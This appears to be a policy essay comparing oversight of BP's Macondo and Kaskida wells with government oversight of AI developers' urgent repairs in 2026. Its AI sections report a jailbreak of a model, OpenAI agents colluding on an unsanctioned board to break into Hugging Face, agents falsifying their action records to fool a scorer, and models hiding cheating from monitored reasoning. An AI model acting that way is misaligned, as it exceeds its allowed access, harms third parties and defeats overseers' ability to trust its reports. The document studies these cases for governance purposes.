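BP calls the lawsuit over approval of its Kaskida deepwater project unfounded and says it can drill safely under US rules, while the Interior Department defends its review as rigorous, according to Particle.news' *Groups Sue to Block Trump Approval of BP's Kaskida Deepwater Project*.

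Earthjustice also says that a loss of control is six to seven times more likely at Kaskida than at a typical deepwater well. The charts in Earthjustice's *Why BP's Kaskida Project Is a Recipe for (Yet Another) Disaster* compare standard wells with high-pressure, high-temperature wells as a class. That ratio is a reason for extra care, but it does not give the probability of a blowout at Kaskida.

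A capping stack has to withstand only the pressure at the wellhead, which is lower than in the reservoir, so a stack like MWCC's might still work if the reservoir pressure is above 15,000 psi. But BP is designing the project around 20,000-psi equipment, which suggests that the wellhead pressure could also exceed 15,000 psi. If it does, BP would need access to a stronger stack.

Approval of the development plan does not settle this, because the containment rule applies to each drilling permit. The groups want proof earlier, before BP commits billions of dollars to the project. Their case would be strongest if the regulator later issued a permit without identifying a stack that could hold the highest pressure expected at the wellhead.

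### Who would judge the next plan

The government and industry have acted on the commission staff's suggestions about equipment more fully than on those about information and expertise.

| Suggestion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plans for stopping a blowout | Required for a deepwater drilling permit, but the containment rule does not require outside experts to review them |
| Wells designed with capping in mind | Operators must analyze this before drilling |
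| Proof that smaller companies can respond | They must meet the same rule and can share a consortium's equipment |
| Better instruments on blowout preventers | The 2016 rule added real-time monitoring of wells, but the containment rule does not require gauges that would keep working after the loss of a rig |
| Early flow measurement | Not part of the containment rule |
| Government expertise | No standing review team in the containment rule or the merger order |

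The gap in flow measurement may be easier to fill. Marcia McNutt said in September 2010 that the government could quickly and reliably measure another leak with the oceanographic methods that had eventually worked at Macondo. Scientists would still need early access to the well, and BP had delayed that access in 2010.

In November 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar proposed an Ocean Energy Safety Institute, partly to develop more technical experts who could help oversee deepwater drilling. Commission staff could not yet tell whether the institute would supply the people needed to oversee an emergency repair.

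BSEE's staff later showed that they understood the standard equipment well enough to plan and supervise a full-scale drill, but judging an untested repair on a damaged well is a different skill. The merger order requires the new agency to expand its inspection program, which already carries out about 12,000 inspections a year. However, inspectors mostly check whether companies follow the rules, as MMS did in May 2010.

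The agency could employ suitable experts even if no regulation or order mentions them. But neither document guarantees that a team with agreed roles and access to company data would be ready on the first day of a blowout.

Faster equipment makes finding science advisors more urgent. In 2010 the government did not call in its science advisors until day 21. If a capping stack reached a well on day 5 of a future blowout, officials might not yet have advisors when they had to decide whether to close the well.

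## What the case shows about government oversight of an AI developer's urgent repair

Suppose an AI company discovers a dangerous fault in a powerful system that many people already use. Only its own staff know the system well enough to fix it quickly, and the government has weeks or months to approve the repair or stop it. Officials would be in much the same position as those who supervised BP in May 2010. The company would have the experts and the data, and the government would have to decide how much of the company's plan to take on trust.

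Writers on AI have drawn other lessons from the Deepwater Horizon disaster. *Democratising AI* (2023) cites the spill as an avoidable accident to support its warning that fierce competition could push AI developers into rash decisions. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) looks at the aftermath, when BP's market value fell by $105 billion, and credits investors with pressing the company to disclose its liabilities and improve its safety practices. During the repair, though, concern about its share price made BP less open with its pressure readings.

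Applying lessons from the Macondo repair to AI means arguing by analogy. Three events in 2026 help test the analogy, because in each one outsiders tried to judge how an AI company was handling a danger.

### Two models withdrawn in June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending software against attack. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

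The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company then tested other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

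Anthropic repaired the safeguard anyway by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

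The government restored access to the models in stages. It held daily talks with Anthropic, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his department had evaluated the risk that the models would be diverted, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

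Anthropic also published four commitments, which it described as a mix of existing work and new proposals:

- It would give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers.
- It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
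- It would work toward a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

### An inquiry at OpenAI

In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

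OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. The scope left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedy would work. The equivalent at Macondo would have been an inquiry that could study the leak but not the plan for the capping stack.

They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its written reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set and invited them back twice, extending their planned two days on the premises to six. They could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their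 report, but they could say when a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued over these terms in the comments on the forum LessWrong. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another thought the inquiry could not count as independent, because any future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more. BP's critics had a similar complaint about data in May 2010, but federal officials could have ordered BP to hand it over, while the three investigators could only ask OpenAI.

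### METR's review of Anthropic

METR staff also worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

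METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public did not see it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing.

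| Case | Who held the data | Who could order a stop | Who judged the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo well, 2010 | BP | The Coast Guard | Mainly BP until late May, then federal officials and their science advisors |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, with Amazon's researchers holding the report of the jailbreak | The Commerce Department | Commerce Department researchers tested it, and Lutnick decided |
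| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI; the investigators had no such power | OpenAI |
| Review of Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR had no such power | No repair to judge; METR assessed the company's account of the risk |

In June the Commerce Department had the power to stop a model and the staff to test a repair, but it acted before showing the company any written evidence. METR had much deeper access to people and records but no power over what either company did next. By July 2010 the government had both the power and the access it needed at Macondo, though getting them had taken most of the spill.

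### Where the comparison holds

AI developers control their data at least as tightly as BP did. At Macondo, Paul Hsieh could test BP's explanation against the known physics of fluids in rock. Wijk and colleagues had no comparable body of outside knowledge, and they depended on OpenAI for the transcripts and for roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyze them.

A developer may also have reasons to make a problem look small. A serious finding can lead to restrictions or lost customers, even though no AI company faces a fine for each unit of harm, as BP did for each barrel spilled. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly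 be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

That gap is far smaller than BP's, whose public figure for most of May was about a twelfth of the real flow, and it does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could make that judgment only because it had read the private version.

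Competitors are among the best reviewers in AI, as they were at Macondo. Exxon and Shell reviewed BP's work there, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the order of 12 June. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

But it redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers. BP's rivals also worked without much of the private data, and training methods are probably worth more to a competing AI company than the details of a ruined well were to Exxon. A government that wants advice from rivals would need to decide in advance what they may see and how they may use it.

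A repair to an AI system can also make matters worse. One LessWrong commenter described how this might happen in training. If developers penalize a model for cheating but still reward it for completing tasks, the most successful behavior is to cheat without revealing it in the written reasoning that people monitor. Developers would detect less cheating, but the model would still cheat where monitors could no longer see it. Similarly, in an underground blowout at Macondo, the leak would have disappeared from the video screens while oil escaped through the rock.

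Stopping the use of a model can also do harm. OpenAI locked away its model so that no one could use it again, but this also kept investigators from experimenting on it. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 deprived organizations of a defensive tool they were using to find flaws. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have cut off some of the people who could have helped with the repair. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored these employees' access to Mythos 5.

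### Where the comparison breaks down

The Macondo well stayed in one place, and cameras showed the leak around the clock. By contrast, OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, whose messages and files made up about 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in a software store. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can fix its own copy, but the other copies will remain unchanged.

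AI is easier to control in another respect. BP could not switch off the well while it worked on a remedy, whereas Anthropic could withdraw two models as soon as the order came. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A jailbreak of a model on the company's own computers might be severe but is not persistent, while a copied model or a group of agents running uncontrolled on other people's servers could be both.

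BP and the government could also tell whether a repair had worked, because they could see whether oil was still flowing and compare the pressure in the closed well with a prediction. Anthropic could similarly test its June repair by retrying the reported jailbreak and counting the failures. But a high score against one technique doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the next, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

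Faults in what a model is inclined to do are much harder to measure, and officials overseeing their repair would have no equivalent of Macondo's pressure gauge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's tests only because training taught it to pass them.

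Government overseers of an AI repair would also have less theory to rely on. The engineers at Macondo disagreed about the state of the well, but not about how pressure, weight and flow were related. Industrial safety also has well-developed methods. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer with a background in refining and chemicals, describes them, including failure analysis, the investigation of near misses and the calculation of risk from probabilities. Those methods work best with a long record of how valves, pipes and pumps fail, and a newly trained model has no such record.

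The most important difference is that a well does not respond to the people watching it. The clogged gauge at Macondo misled scientists by accident, whereas the agents at OpenAI worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such tampering in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of it was small in scale, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the test's automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

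The team had far too much material to read by hand, so they analyzed it with AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. Anyone overseeing such a repair would want records that the faulty system cannot alter and an unrelated model to help read them.

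The law was also clearer in 2010, when the Clean Water Act gave the government command of the whole response. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A congressional letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called this "a significant new application" of those powers to advanced AI. Export licensing lets the department control who may have a model and withhold permission until it is satisfied, but it does not put an official in charge of repairing the model. Lutnick also kept the right to change the license requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

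Officials also used influence without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that they had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. Congress had put the government's powers over oil spills into statute long before BP's well blew out.

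### Proposals for an AI emergency

Researchers were working on emergency plans for AI well before these events. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for developers, includes an invented incident in which one copy of a model takes computing power from the others. In the first hour, about 15 percent of requests get irrelevant answers, but people see only a tenth of these, so the visible symptom affects about 1.5 percent of requests. In the next hour, about 30 percent of requests get irrelevant answers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) suggested making companies submit response plans to an agency, but said it was unclear who in the US government would receive them.

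*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes the most specific proposal on legal powers. A company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through named contacts and possibly an emergency phone line like the one for nuclear incidents. The agency would then coordinate any work to contain the harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what writers on AI have taken from nuclear regulation and finds several calls for a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. One work it covers recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

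A single agency would avoid some of the 2010 confusion about who had authority. A 24-hour rule would help less if the company had not noticed the fault, because the 24 hours start only at discovery.

Other proposals concern response plans and exercises. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) would have companies give selected agencies a "safety case", a document explaining why a system is safe in its intended use, before using certain powerful systems internally. Governments, companies and outside experts would use it to write a disaster plan setting out what each could do after an incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies give governments the accident scenarios from their own hazard studies to use in response plans and exercises. It cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found governments underprepared for a major AI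 incident in the next one to three years.

These ideas address a weakness in BP's 2010 spill plan. If outside engineers had helped write the plan, they would probably have asked where BP would get a capping stack.

CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening* (2026) calls for AI companies to join the Incident Command System, the standard structure that US emergency services adopted widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It mainly argues that people who have trained together work better in a crisis. Macondo only partly supports this, because the Coast Guard had a command structure and recent practice but could not assess BP's engineering. A clear chain of command establishes who decides, but responders also need someone who can judge what the company proposes.

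Since the incidents of 2026, companies have given more outsiders access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed that developers log all cases of AI misbehavior and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally through independent researchers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

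OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Embedded evaluators could avoid the slow start that the laboratory scientists had in Houston, because someone already working inside the company would know what data to ask for. But these arrangements remain voluntary, and an evaluator has no authority over a repair unless the company or the government grants it.

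Such preparation is more valuable in AI than in oil because events move faster. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 19 days, less time than the government took to call in its science advisors in 2010. At OpenAI, less than three days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the start of the mass attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside investigators did not agree on an inquiry until 29 July, more than two weeks after the end of the period they were to study.

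### Whether officials should approve the technical steps

BP's record in May 2010 is a good argument for requiring approval. Officials did not ask whether the cofferdam and the top kill would work, and both failed for reasons that outsiders or BP's own engineers had foreseen. The closer review of BP's later plans caused only a short delay. Requiring approval also helps officials get information, since they can refuse permission until the company answers their questions. The investigators at OpenAI had no comparable leverage over the remedy.

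The first argument against government approval is that the reviewers may lack the skill to judge a repair. Scientific American's *Catastrophic Thinking* reported that BP had played down the risks of drilling in documents for its regulator, which was chronically short of money and ignored its own scientists' advice. Approval from such an agency provides no real check, and it may reassure the public when it should not. Skilled reviewers make mistakes too. Chu's advisors wanted to reopen a sound well on 15 July, and if Anthropic's tests are right, the June order shut down a widely used model over something that much weaker models could already do.

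Regulation can also be too slow for the technology. A post on AI risk, *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warning that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind current practice. Leveson thought it much better for a company's managers to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where they do not. AI changes every few months, so detailed rules for repairs would probably be out of date before anyone needed them. This objection applies less to having qualified people review a particular repair when it is needed.

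How long the government can spend reviewing a repair depends largely on whether the company can switch the system off. Every day of review at Macondo let more oil escape. While Fable 5 was offline, nobody could misuse it, so the government could take time over the new classifier, though the delay hurt the company and its users. If agents were attacking other companies' servers, waiting for approval could do more harm than a flawed first response. The government would do better to let the developer contain the attack immediately and report what it had done, but require approval for steps that the developer could not undo, such as deleting the model or its records.

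Officials and the developer would also need to agree beforehand on what the test results should lead to. At Macondo, a rule that they had accepted before the test gave them time to find out that the well was sound. No such rule existed for Fable 5, and the two sides argued about the seriousness of the jailbreak after the shutdown. Anthropic has acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Its draft scale would score a jailbreak on four points:

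- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

The company has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. The 2010 rule went further by setting a time limit for every range of pressure. A comparable rule for AI would specify which scores justify withdrawing a model, who decides, and what a repaired safeguard must achieve before the model can return.

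A model could also return in steps, as in June, when Mythos 5 went back to a list of trusted organizations before Fable 5 went back to the public. Installing the capping stack and closing it similarly required separate permissions. A developer could release a repaired model to a small group first, with an agreed period for outside testers to try to break the new safeguard. If a model might conceal the fault during testing, a trial period without problems would be much weaker evidence than the steady pressure in the closed well.
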